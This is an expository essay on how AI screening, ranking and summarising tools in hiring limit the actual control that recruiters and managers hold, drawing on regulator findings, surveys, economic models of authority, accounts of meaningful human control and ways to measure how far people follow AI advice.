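# Human control over hiring decisions when AI shapes the options

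## How people and software share the work of hiring

Software can take part in every stage of hiring, from drafting the job advertisement and searching for candidates to sorting applications and summarising interviews. Much of this software now uses artificial intelligence (AI), which here covers both programs that learn from past data to score or match people and newer generative programs that write text. A person usually still makes the final choice. Shared decision-making means that software does part of the work leading to a decision and a person does the rest. How much control the person keeps depends a good deal on which parts the software does, so it helps to follow one vacancy from start to finish.

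Suppose a company needs a payroll analyst. The payroll manager spends half an hour on a call telling a recruiter what the job involves. A chatbot turns the transcript into an advertisement, a list of requirements and interview questions, and the recruiter changes a few words and posts the advertisement. Two hundred people apply. Screening software scores every application against the requirements and shows the recruiter the top 20. She never learns who the other 180 are. She ignores the scores, reads the 20 applications in whatever order she likes, interviews six people and sends three names to the manager, who offers one of them the job. Nobody overrules her, and she can truthfully say that people chose the new analyst, but they chose only from the 20 applicants the software selected.

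### The five stages

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, divides hiring into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. In job design, someone sets out the job's responsibilities, typically the hiring manager (the person with the vacancy to fill). In sourcing, a recruiter looks for candidates, either by advertising and waiting for applications or by approaching promising people directly. In screening, the recruiter compares the application materials with the requirements. Those who pass are interviewed, sometimes by several teams or by increasingly senior staff, and a hiring manager may then choose one for an offer. The recruiter may work in the employer's human resources (HR) department or for an outside agency, and sometimes the hiring manager also does the recruiting.

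The software vendor's staff may never see an applicant, but their work affects every applicant the software scores. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes how recruiters set weights for qualities such as adaptability or resourcefulness, and how hiring managers and technical or psychological specialists help configure the scoring models. Because this work happens long before anyone applies, the ICO does not accept it as human involvement in the decision about a particular candidate. That seems right, since the people who set the weights have not considered that candidate.

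### What the tools take in and put out

General chatbots such as ChatGPT tend to come in first, at job design, where they turn a prompt, transcript or document into text such as a job description, interview questions or a rubric (a scoring guide for interviewers). This text settles what will later count as a good candidate, although it doesn't evaluate any individual. Recruiters can also use the same chatbot at screening by pasting in a CV and a job description and asking for a percentage match, as one recruiter in the study by Surati and colleagues did.

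Search and matching systems take in a description of the job and a large collection of profiles or applications, and put out a list of people. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review built around 40 representative works, write the steps as a chain:

*q* → *q̂* → *R* → *F* → *L*

Here *q* is the hiring need as the employer expresses it, and *q̂* is the structured list of requirements that the software makes from it. The software then retrieves a pool *R* from all available candidates, up to some maximum number. Explicit rules cut *R* down to *F*, and a ranking step orders *F* into the list *L*. The remaining steps are the evidence on each candidate, a judgement, and an action such as an invitation. The order matters because each step works only on what earlier steps let through. If the software misreads a scanned CV or does not recognise a rare job title,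 a qualified person may never enter *R*, and then even a perfect ranking will leave them out.

The rules that turn *R* into *F* are often knock-out filters, which pass or reject an applicant based on a yes or no answer. Employers told the ICO that they ask these questions, known in the trade as "kill questions", at the very start, for example to check whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK. The ICO's *Key findings* chapter treats the result as the enforcement of a fixed rule rather than a decision, because the software weighs nothing about the candidate. That is reasonable where the rule reflects a real legal or professional requirement, but less so where the software has turned a preference into a requirement without anyone being told, or has read a missing answer as a no. Zhao and Wei list both among the failures to look for.

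A match score, which vendors also sell as a "fit" or suitability score, reduces information about a candidate to a number, a percentage or a colour. The information may come from a CV, written answers, a psychometric test or the record of a behaviour game. Ranking tools put candidates in order by these scores. The scores appeal to employers with too many applications to read closely. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment.

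Some interview tools score candidates from written answers or a transcript, and some of these evaluate language and tone in a video interview to predict personality. Others only record, transcribe and summarise interviews. A recruiter can ask a summarising tool for everything the candidate said about pay, or for a digest to put in the file for the hiring manager. These summaries can affect the decision, even though producing them looks like clerical work. If the hiring manager reads the digest and not the transcript, they decide without whatever the digest leaves out.

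Agents go further because they can carry out a whole stage of hiring. Zhao and Wei reserve the term recruiting agent for a system that keeps track of a case, uses tools such as web search, and adapts its next step to what it has found. They sort recruitment software into five levels of automation. At the first level, the software only extracts or rewrites text. At the second, it recommends people from a fixed collection. At the third, it supports several steps and hands over to a person with evidence on each criterion. At the fourth, it searches and asks questions adaptively but cannot take any consequential outside action. At the fifth, it can contact a candidate or change records in another system.

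Zhao and Wei distinguish what an agent can do from what the employer permits it to do. They grade permission on a scale of four levels: observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, and execute. They treat the authority to hire as separate from both capability and permission, so an agent may conduct interviews without anyone's approval while a person still decides whom to hire. None of the 40 works in their review shows that software could safely make the final decision.

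### Where the person stands

A person's option set is the candidates they see and can choose among. In the payroll case, the recruiter's option set has 20 people and the hiring manager's has three. A shortlist is a reduced option set that a person or program passes on for closer review, so the software made one shortlist and the recruiter made another.

A recommendation is a score, rank or label that software assigns to candidates to show a person which ones to prefer. The person overrides the software by deciding against its recommendation, as when the recruiter interviews the candidate ranked nineteenth and skips the one ranked first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it is a risk wherever software makes recommendations. The recruiter in the example seems free of it because she ignored the scores, but the shortlist still limited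 her choice. She could have overridden the software's exclusion of the other 180 candidates only if the system had let her open the full list and she had thought to do so.

Employers often describe the person's role as "human in the loop". Strictly, the term means that a person must act before the system's output takes effect, so no invitation goes out until the recruiter approves it. A supervisor has less control, because the software acts on its own while the person watches, checks a sample, or steps in after a complaint. One recruiter can hold both roles at once. She may approve each of 20 invitations by hand while the system sends 180 rejections by itself, which she could stop only if she went looking for them.

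A person can also take a required action with little review. The ICO describes a manager who sees every applicant rated red, amber or green, along with their answers. Her training tells her to review all of the scores, but in practice she looks first at the greens, may read some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although she clicks on each rejection, the ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. These rejections are easy to overlook if "the" human decision in hiring is taken to mean the job offer. The ICO's guidance for employers, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, counts shortlisting a candidate and rejecting one as recruitment decisions in their own right.

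### How common the tools are

Surveys differ widely on how people and software share the work of hiring, partly because they ask different people different questions. The most careful recent source is probably *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of employers in New Jersey. It found that AI use remained modest in every phase of hiring. Use was highest in sourcing, lower in decision support and lowest in collecting and assessing information about applicants. The same establishments used AI more for non-managerial vacancies than for managerial ones. *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, an older survey by Liu, Eaton and largely the same team, gives figures for individual stages, but it dates from March to June 2023 and the tools have changed a great deal since. Of 233 organisations, most of them midsize or large, 38% used no AI hiring tool.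 Among the rest, 18% always or often used AI to score and rank candidates, and 46% never did.

In 2025, 18% of the German establishments surveyed by the Weizenbaum Institute, a research institute in Berlin, regularly used AI in personnel work and another 7% were piloting it, according to *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* ("Growing use of AI in the world of work"). The share using AI for hiring is, if anything, lower, because personnel work includes much besides hiring.

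In the third quarter of 2025, the staffing company Randstad and the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, surveyed 538 HR managers in Germany (Randstad, 2025). Among firms that used AI in recruiting, 70% used it to write job advertisements, 33% to analyse CVs or questionnaires, 31% to preselect applicants and about 6% to conduct interviews by chatbot. Large firms, whose practices affect more applicants, were twice as likely as the smallest to use it to analyse CVs or questionnaires (47% against 23%). In Australia, the professional body for HR staff, AHRI (2025), found that 49% of employers used no AI in recruitment or selection. Among those that did, screening and shortlisting were among the most popular uses.

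Polls by companies with a commercial interest vary much more widely. The job board iHire (2025) surveyed 529 US employers and found that 25.9% used AI in recruitment. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* takes its figure from a 2026 poll of US hiring managers by MyPerfectResume, a firm that sells help with writing CVs. According to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, 20.0% of European companies used AI for any purpose in 2025. Europe and the United States differ, and a poll of hiring managers over-represents firms that hire a lot, but those two differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

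The share of applicants whom software rejects before any person has looked at them bears most directly on control, but the data on it are the weakest. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65% of employers say that AI automatically rejects candidates before human review, and 14% say that it rejects more than half of all applicants. If the 65% has the same base as the 73% who use AI in hiring, about nine in ten of those users let it reject people unseen. Resume Genius, also a CV-writing firm, got a very different answer in the same year. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 19% of its respondents said that AI screens out some candidates by rules that people set, and only 6% said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. In a UK poll of 1,000 HR and talent professionals by the background-checking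 firm Zinc, which the ICO cites, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Differences in wording may explain much of the gap. For example, a manager whose system drops applicants without a work permit could truthfully answer yes to MyPerfectResume and no to Resume Genius.

The ICO's own evidence is better than any of these polls, though it doesn't provide a percentage. The regulator relied on volunteers and did not audit anyone, so employers with something to hide presumably did not take part. Most of the volunteers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated ones. It often saw signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO called on businesses to review how they use automated decisions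 in recruitment.

Even a reliable count of unseen rejections would not show how much control the payroll recruiter has. Her employer could truthfully report that a person reviewed every candidate on the list. But the software might still have determined who got the job when it picked the 20, or she might have chosen someone whom neither the software nor another recruiter would have picked. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of whether the person's final say changes who gets the job.

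## Formal authority, actual control and the limits a shortlist sets

Formal authority is the recognised right to make the final decision, and the payroll recruiter has it over interviews because nobody can overrule her. Actual control is the degree to which the outcome depends on her own judgement and would change if that judgement changed. Different people can hold the two even in organisations that use no AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) points out that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. The paper calls actual control "real authority" and uses an economic model to explain why someone with the full right to decide may sensibly accept another person's choice.

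### Why a person in charge follows an adviser

The model has two people, a principal who holds formal authority and an agent who looks into the options and recommends one. There are at least three options. They look identical until someone studies them, and at least one is so bad that the principal would rather do nothing than pick blindly. With probability *E* the principal's own study tells her what every option is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent succeeds with probability *e*. Her best option is worth *B* to her. The agent recommends the option he likes best, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. If her effort costs *g*(*E*), her expected payoff is

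*u* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

The first term covers cases where she has studied the options and picks her favourite. The second covers cases where only the agent has studied them and she accepts his recommendation. If neither has learned anything, she does nothing and her payoff is zero.

Suppose the recruiter is the principal and the screening software is the adviser. Software has no career to advance, but *α* can still measure how good its top candidate is by the recruiter's own standards, compared with the one she would have picked. Suppose also that she has time to form her own view on one vacancy in five (*E* = 0.2), the software has enough data to recommend someone for nine in ten (*e* = 0.9), and *α* = 0.7. She then makes the choice herself in 20% of cases, the software's choice stands in 72%, and the post stays open in 8%. Before subtracting her effort, she gets 0.704*B*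 on average. If she refused every recommendation she had not checked, she would get only 0.2*B*. She therefore does better by following the software, and she keeps her formal authority, but her own judgement settles only one case in five.

A little more study would benefit the recruiter at a rate of (1 − *αe*)*B*, or 0.37*B* in this example. If the software could recommend someone only half the time, the rate would be 0.65*B*. A recruiter therefore has less reason to check a good adviser than a poor one, so a drop in checking is not in itself a sign of automation bias. But Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal knows *α*. A recruiter with new software does not, and she can only find out by doing the checking that the software seems to make unnecessary.

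Overload and urgency make her more likely to accept recommendations, even though she keeps the right to decide. A principal who supervises many agents has less attention for each. In the version of Aghion and Tirole's model with a deadline, the principal checks less when a delay uses up more of the time in which the decision has value, and if *α* is high enough she approves without checking. A recruiter with thirty vacancies, whose best candidates may take other jobs by Friday, has both problems.

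In the original setting, an overloaded principal benefits because a subordinate who expects little interference works harder to find good projects. In the model, a firm even does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded. I doubt screening software offers this benefit, because it does not work better when people check it less.

Formal authority is of some use even to a principal who hasn't studied the options. If one of them would lose her money, she can refuse to approve the agent's proposal until he proves it isn't that one. Similarly, a recruiter could refuse to interview candidates unless the software provides evidence that they have the required qualification.

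### Giving the final say to the person or to the AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to an employer that has both a human agent and an AI. One of their two running examples is an AI that helps to filter job applicants. The employer is now the principal and the hiring manager is the agent. The manager may notice things about an applicant that a CV leaves out, but may also want to discriminate by race or gender. *E* becomes the probability that the AI identifies the employer's preferred candidate, and *e* the probability that the manager's own study succeeds. With *B* set to 1, the employer's payoff is

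- *eα* + (1 − *e*)*E* if the manager has the final say
- *E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* if the AI has it

If the manager's effort were fixed, the employer should never prefer the manager, because the second payoff is larger by *eE*(1 − *α*) at any given level of effort. But a manager who expects the AI's choice to prevail has less reason to study the candidates, and may "fall asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it. In their model, the reason to give a person the final say is that the person then makes more effort.

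The final say does not keep the manager fully awake, either. How much effort the manager makes also depends on *β*, the value of the AI's choice to the manager as a fraction of the manager's own favourite. With the simplest cost of effort that the paper uses, a manager who has the final say chooses *e* = 1 − *βE*. Let *α* and *β* both be 0.8:

| Probability that the AI finds the employer's preferred candidate | Probability that the manager forms an independent view | Employer's payoff |
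|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.87 |

The manager has the final say in every row. A mediocre AI leaves the employer worse off than no AI, because the manager's drop in effort outweighs the AI's help. A very good AI leaves the employer better off, although the manager's own judgement settles little more than a quarter of the cases. Less human control can therefore accompany either worse or better hiring. Athey and colleagues also identify conditions in which an employer does best by limiting the AI's accuracy, or by choosing an AI with a bias the manager dislikes, so that the manager keeps working. These are deductions from assumptions about effort, and only experiments can test whether managers behave this way.

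### What a shortlist rules out

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can always recover control by studying the options herself, because she then learns about every one and may pick any of them. A shortlist removes that remedy, since the payroll recruiter could spend a week on her 20 applications and still know nothing about the other 180.

If a person can choose only from the applicants whom the software shows, an applicant has to pass both steps to get through:

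P(selected) = P(shown) × P(chosen if shown)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds however good or bad the software and the person are. Since the second factor cannot exceed 1, a candidate's chance of being selected cannot exceed their chance of appearing on the list.

Suppose 10 of the 200 payroll applicants are suitable, and the software's shortlist of 20 includes 6 of them. A reviewer who recognises every suitable applicant on the shortlist still misses the other 4. A reviewer who recognises 90% of them finds 5.4 on average, and training could raise that towards 6 but no further. Losses also compound across stages. If three successive stages each keep 80% of the suitable applicants, 51% remain at the end.

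The employer may not mind, since it has one vacancy and six suitable people, but the four whom the software left out have more reason to. The recruiter had no control over what happened to those four, because no opinion she formed of them could have changed the result.

The same formula shows how an early difference between groups persists. If a larger employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and its software shows the recruiter 12% of the first group and 6% of the second, she sees 120 people from the first and 60 from the second. If she then treats the groups equally and chooses 10% of each, she selects 12 and 6, so the second group's selection rate is still half that of the first. The ratio stays at 0.5 whatever rate she uses, as long as it is the same for both groups.

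To give both groups the same overall selection rate, she would have to choose shortlisted people from the second group at twice the rate she chooses them from the first, for example 20% against 10%. This is impossible if she chooses more than half of those she sees from the first group, because she would need more than 100% of the second. She would also need to know that the software had advanced the groups at different rates, which she cannot tell from the shortlist. One-third of the people on it are from the second group, but she would see the same share if the software had treated everyone alike and half as many people from that group had applied. Unequal rates do not prove that the software is unfair, since the groups may differ in relevant qualifications, but she cannot investigate that from the shortlist either.

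All this depends on the person having no other way to reach the applicants. If she can search outside the list, the formula gains a second term:

P(selected) = P(shown) × P(chosen if shown) + P(not shown) × P(found and chosen if not shown)

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has a set-up of this kind. Kaya and Bogers (2026) explain in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that its recruiters first see a list of recommended candidates, which they may use or skip, and can then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. The software's list therefore does not cap anyone's chances. How much the second term adds depends on whether recruiters search and whether their searches find people the software missed.

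### Filters, rankings and scores

Software that shows every applicant can still influence the choice. To see how, it helps to split the second factor in two, because a recruiter may have an application in front of her without ever reading it:

P(selected) = P(on the list) × P(read if on the list) × P(chosen if read)

A filter changes the first factor by removing options. A ranking keeps every candidate but changes the second, because the person in first place is more likely to get attention than the person in 150th. A score changes the third, because a recruiter who has seen "58% match" may read the same CV less generously. Most products combine the three by using the score to order the list and often to cut it off.

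These differences affect which remedies work. Asking recruiters to think for themselves might weaken the effect of a score, but it doesn't help an applicant whom a filter has removed. Hiding the scores doesn't change the order of a ranked list. A ranking can also become a filter without any change in the software. If a recruiter has time to read only the first 20 of 200 ranked applications, the other 180 have no more chance than if the software had deleted them, though the employer could truthfully say that she had access to all 200.

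### Two accounts of meaningful control

Meaningful control is actual control by a person who has the information, time, skill and power to use it well. One influential philosophical account of what it requires comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a human in the loop is not enough. The person may be able to influence some parts of the process but not those that matter most morally, or may have too little information or too few options, like someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on.

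They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system should be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The second, tracing, is that an outcome should always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. They also insist that a controller must be able to understand what the system can really do, so a name on an approval form would hardly satisfy the second condition.

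In the payroll case, suppose the software drops a woman who has run a payroll for twelve years because it does not recognise her job title, "wages clerk". Tracking has failed, because her experience, the fact most relevant to the vacancy, had no effect on the result. Tracking also fails if the manager called experience with an accounting package "nice to have" but the chatbot recorded it as essential. The software then applies the written criteria perfectly but no longer responds to the manager's reasons.

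Tracing is harder to judge. The manager described the job, the recruiter changed a few words in the requirements, and the vendor's staff built the scoring. All of them contributed to the woman's rejection, but possibly none understood how the requirements and the scoring would combine to exclude her. If so, the employer cannot properly trace the outcome to anyone, even though it can name a human at every step.

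Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the individual who oversees the system. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and call an overseer effective if and only if that person meets four conditions:

- causal power, the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what an intervention would do
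- self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due

On their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the context.

The payroll recruiter does well on these conditions for the 20 applicants, since she can accept or reject any of them, has their applications and has time to read them. For the other 180, she does badly. If she cannot open the full list, she has no causal power over what happens to them. If she can open it but the system has already sent the rejections and closed the files, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to make a difference. Either way, she lacks epistemic access because she does not know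 whom the software removed or why.

The recruiter's intentions may also be a problem. Sterz and colleagues discuss an HR manager who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite additional people who look less suitable. Even sensible safeguards can backfire. A recruiter who must file a report every time she departs from the software's output may leave a bad recommendation alone if she thinks she could not explain her decision well.

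The two accounts can lead to different conclusions. A manager might write the criteria personally, test them on old applications and know what they exclude, then let the software screen everyone without any review. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could well accept this as control, since the results follow the manager's reasons and can be traced to someone who understood the system. Sterz and colleagues would ask who could step in if it went wrong. For hiring, their question seems more useful in daily practice, because criteria that worked on last year's applicants will eventually fail on someone like the wages clerk. But the first account is more useful for finding mistakes made before the overseer gets involved, such as the chatbot's use of "essential".

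Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on the four conditions and offer a way to combine the two concerns. They separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results over many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. A third layer enforces legal and contractual duties. A real-time overseer with only a shortlist could not see the 12% and 6% figures in the earlier example, but anyone with the totals could. When Gaube and colleagues tried their scheme on a hiring case, writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two formally appointed overseers. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

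### The case for delegating and narrowing

A defender of screening software could fairly say that this sets a standard no employer has ever met. Before AI, the payroll manager would not have read 200 applications either, and would have relied on a recruiter to pick a few. Delegating is a common way to use authority. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a principal who approves a proposal because she has not studied it from one who could overrule it but saves her interventions for important matters. The second principal can take back whatever control she has given up.

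Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise build on a theory of responsibility in which people can remain responsible for a decision after handing it to a machine. If the payroll manager decides that experience counts and a degree does not, understands how the software will apply this rule, and can change it next week, the 180 rejections carry out the manager's own judgement. The software may apply that judgement more faithfully than a tired recruiter reading her 150th application.

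Narrowing can also improve the choice. Suppose the recruiter has ten hours and 200 applications, 10 of them from suitable people. She can spend three minutes on every application, or half an hour on each of 20 shortlisted ones. Suppose too that she recognises half of the suitable people in three minutes and 90% of them in half an hour. If she reads everything, she finds 5 suitable applicants. If she reads a shortlist that contains 6 of them, she finds 5.4. With these figures, which are invented but not absurd, the filter helps as long as it keeps more than about 56% of the suitable people. If it keeps only half, she finds 4.5, fewer than she would have found without it. Anyone who objects to all shortlists would have to explain why a hurried look at every applicant gives a person more control than a careful look at some.

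Sterz and colleagues describe systems that offer a person a set of possible answers, which contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts alone; otherwise the person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people and system together were more accurate when the person had to stay within the set. This is good evidence that restricting a person's choices does not always do harm. The finding applies only partly to hiring, because the probability guarantee requires a correct answer, and employers rarely find out whether an applicant they rejected would have done the job well.

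### Shortlists with a statistical guarantee

Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, bring a guarantee of this sort to shortlists. Their method works with any program that gives each candidate a score. The employer says how many qualified people the shortlist should contain, for example 5 from a pool of 100, and supplies records of past candidates who turned out to be qualified or not. The algorithm looks for the highest cut-off score at which enough of those past candidates were both qualified and above the cut-off. In this example, "enough" means 5% of all the past candidates plus a safety margin:

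margin = √( ln(2/*p*) / (2*n*) )

Here *n* is the number of past candidates and *p* is the risk of failure that the employer accepts. With 10,000 records and a risk of 10%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the algorithm aims for about 6.2 qualified people per 100. At the same risk, the target rises to 8.9 with 1,000 records and 17.2 with 100. If 20 people in the pool are qualified, a target of 17.2 means shortlisting nearly all of them. An employer that knows little about how its scores perform therefore has to read a long list, which seems fair.

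Wang and colleagues tested this on US Census data. They simulated pools of 100 people and counted those with a job as "qualified", which was about 20% of each pool. Their shortlists contained enough qualified people, while those from three common methods without such a guarantee did not. When the researchers made the scores less accurate, their lists grew longer but still contained enough qualified people. The test is a good check of the mathematics but provides little evidence about hiring, because whether someone has a job is a poor measure of whether they suit a particular one.

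A second version accounts for differences between groups. As Wang and colleagues made the scores noisier for minority candidates only, the ordinary version shortlisted fewer and fewer of them. The second version, which sets a separate cut-off for each group and lengthens the list where the scores are less certain, kept enough qualified people from both groups. It addresses the gap between 12% and 6% where it arises, rather than leaving the recruiter to make up for it later.

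The guarantee covers the average number of qualified people over many pools, so a particular vacancy can still get a poor shortlist. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen even with perfectly calibrated scores, which are right on average at every level. They also give a bound for single pools, but it is weak when the target is small. For a target of 5 and a further 10% risk of failure, the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. For a target of 20, it guarantees at least 10. The guarantee also assumes that future candidates resemble past ones and do not tailor their applications to the software.

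The guarantee also does not protect the people left out. If a pool has 20 qualified candidates, a shortlist with 6 of them meets the guarantee to the employer but leaves out 14. The method lets the employer choose how many qualified people to see and how much risk to accept. This is more control than a vendor's unexplained cut-off allows, but the scores still determine which qualified people the employer sees.

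### Control over the criteria

The argument for delegation therefore seems right when the person who sets the criteria understands their effects and can change them. Both conditions can easily be met on paper without being met in practice. A manager who approves a chatbot's list of requirements without asking whom it will exclude has, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, formal authority over the criteria but little actual control. The right to reopen a decision has the same weakness. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent go ahead and can stop him later at a cost. She does so only when she discovers that the loss is larger than the cost, but a recruiter who never sees the rejected applicants will not discover any loss.

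Reading some of the rejected applications would help, though a sample from a single vacancy can easily miss the suitable ones. Suppose that 4 of the 180 rejected payroll applicants are suitable and the recruiter reads 20 of the 180 applications at random. The chance that her sample includes none of the four is 62%, and she could wrongly conclude that the filter works well. If she does the same for ten similar vacancies, the chance of finding no suitable applicant falls below 1%, and on average she finds between four and five. This sampling would double the number of applications she reads. Any suitable applicants she found would give whoever sets the criteria a reason to revise them, though probably too late for the people already rejected.

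## How researchers measure perceived and actual control

Researchers measure perceived control, which some studies call perceived agency, by asking people how far they believe a decision is theirs. To measure actual control, researchers have to look at what people decide and whether their decisions change when the software's advice changes. Even then, the decisions are hard to interpret unless the researcher has some idea of what the person would have decided without the software.

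### Questions and rating scales

In interviews, Surati and colleagues asked recruiters how much they felt "still in control of the final decision", as opposed to the system "guiding or constraining your choices". They also asked indirect questions about whether an AI summary had ever changed a recruiter's impression of a candidate, how recruiters explained a choice to their managers when AI had helped shape it, and whether they would know what to do if the AI stopped working tomorrow. The indirect questions are probably more useful, because a recruiter who hears "final decision" is likely to think only of the job offer.

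The interviewers asked people to reconstruct their most recent hire, because people can recall one case more accurately than they can describe a habit. They also worded two questions, on lost skills and on the benefits of AI, to make recruiters feel less awkward about admitting how they used it. The team then labelled passages in the transcripts with codes such as "Human Agency Maintained" and "Deference to AI". Agreement between the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is good evidence that the team understood what the recruiters believed, but the recruiters could still be wrong about how much control they had.

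Researchers use rating scales to measure how much control and responsibility people feel they have. They might ask people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that "I could have decided otherwise" (control) or "I would have to answer for this choice" (responsibility). The two ratings can differ a lot. For example, a recruiter who signs off a list she cannot change may feel fully responsible for it but hardly in control of it. Autonomy differs from both. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a résumé-screening experiment, describes it as a capacity to act on one's own beliefs, values, motivations and reasons.

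Experiments on AI advice seldom include scales like these. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers rarely measured lost agency. They more often asked about confidence, trust in the system, mental effort or the usefulness of the advice. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measures of control, because a person can distrust an adviser and still follow the advice as the best available, or trust the adviser and reject a particular recommendation.

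Wilson and colleagues came closer to measuring control by asking participants, "how important were the AI recommendations in helping you make decisions?" Participants could answer "very", "moderately" or "not important", and they also rated the quality of the recommendations as good, fair or poor.

### Agreement, overrides and switches

The simplest behavioural measures compare final decisions with the software's recommendations:

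agreement rate = final decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions

override rate = final decisions that depart from the recommendation ÷ all decisions

If the software makes a recommendation on every file, the two add up to 100%. Employers can calculate both from ordinary records. The switch fraction requires more, because the researcher must know what the person thought before seeing the advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define it as

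switch fraction = decisions switched to match the AI ÷ decisions on which person and AI first disagreed

Suppose two recruiters, Nora and Tom, each screen 100 applications that software has marked "advance" or "reject". For each application, they write down their own decision, then see the software's mark and can change their decision. Nora's initial decisions match the software's marks on 90 applications, and she changes nothing. Tom's initial decisions match on 60, and he changes 30 of the other 40 to match the software.

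| | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before seeing the software's mark | 90 | 60 |
| Disagreed at first | 10 | 40 |
| Switched to the software's side | 0 | 30 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Switch fraction | 0% | 75% |

Without the software's marks, Nora would have made the same 100 decisions, but Tom would have made 30 of his differently. An employer that stores only final decisions could not detect this difference. Nora's 0% is uncertain, though, because it comes from only ten disagreements. Someone who switches a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of never switching in ten disagreements.

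Researchers do not all use the same denominator for the switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis describe it as the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. If that means all decisions, Tom's figure is 30%, not 75%, so anyone comparing studies has to check which denominator each one uses.

Twenty of the 22 experiments in their review used a two-step design, in which people make a decision, see the advice and can then revise their decision. Recruiters often work differently. For example, the manager the ICO describes sees the red, amber and green ratings alongside the applicants' answers. People may be reluctant to drop a view they have committed to, so a two-step experiment may understate how much a score influences someone who sees it before deciding.

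When people give ratings instead of yes-or-no decisions, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − initial rating) ÷ (AI's rating − initial rating)

If a recruiter rates a candidate 60 out of 100, sees that the software's rating is 80 and revises hers to 75, the weight she gives the software's rating is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she kept her rating, and 1 means that she adopted the software's. The weight is undefined when the two initial ratings are the same, and it becomes erratic when they are close. If the software's rating had been 62 and she had moved to 65 for reasons of her own, the weight would be 2.5. Averages can also mislead, because a recruiter who always moves halfway to the software's rating has the same average weight, 0.5, as one who adopts it for half of the candidates and ignores it for the rest.

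### Varying the recommendation at random

Researchers can measure influence without asking for an initial decision if they vary the recommendation at random:

influence = P(chosen if the AI recommends the candidate) − P(chosen if it does not)

Random variation matters because good software tends to recommend people whom the recruiter would have liked anyway. Suppose a recruiter interviews 50% of the candidates her software recommends and 10% of the others, a gap of 40 percentage points. If she would have interviewed 45% and 12% of the same two groups with the recommendations hidden, 33 of those points reflect her existing agreement with the recommendations, and only 7 reflect their influence. Randomly assigning recommendations removes this problem because recommended and unrecommended candidates are then equally good on average.

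Wilson and colleagues applied the idea to groups of candidates. In each of four rounds, participants picked three people from five résumés. Two candidates were White, two belonged to one other racial group, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Earlier raters had judged the work histories of the four qualified candidates to be similar in quality. Three picks from these four could not split evenly, so every valid response favoured one group. The researchers could therefore estimate how the probability of favouring White candidates changed with the recommendations. For high-status jobs, that probability rose from 49% with no recommendations to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates, an influence of 41 points.

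The round without AI always came first so that earlier advice could not affect it. Practice or tiredness may therefore have contributed to the later results, but probably not much, because a round with balanced recommendations, which came at a random point among the other three, also gave 49%.

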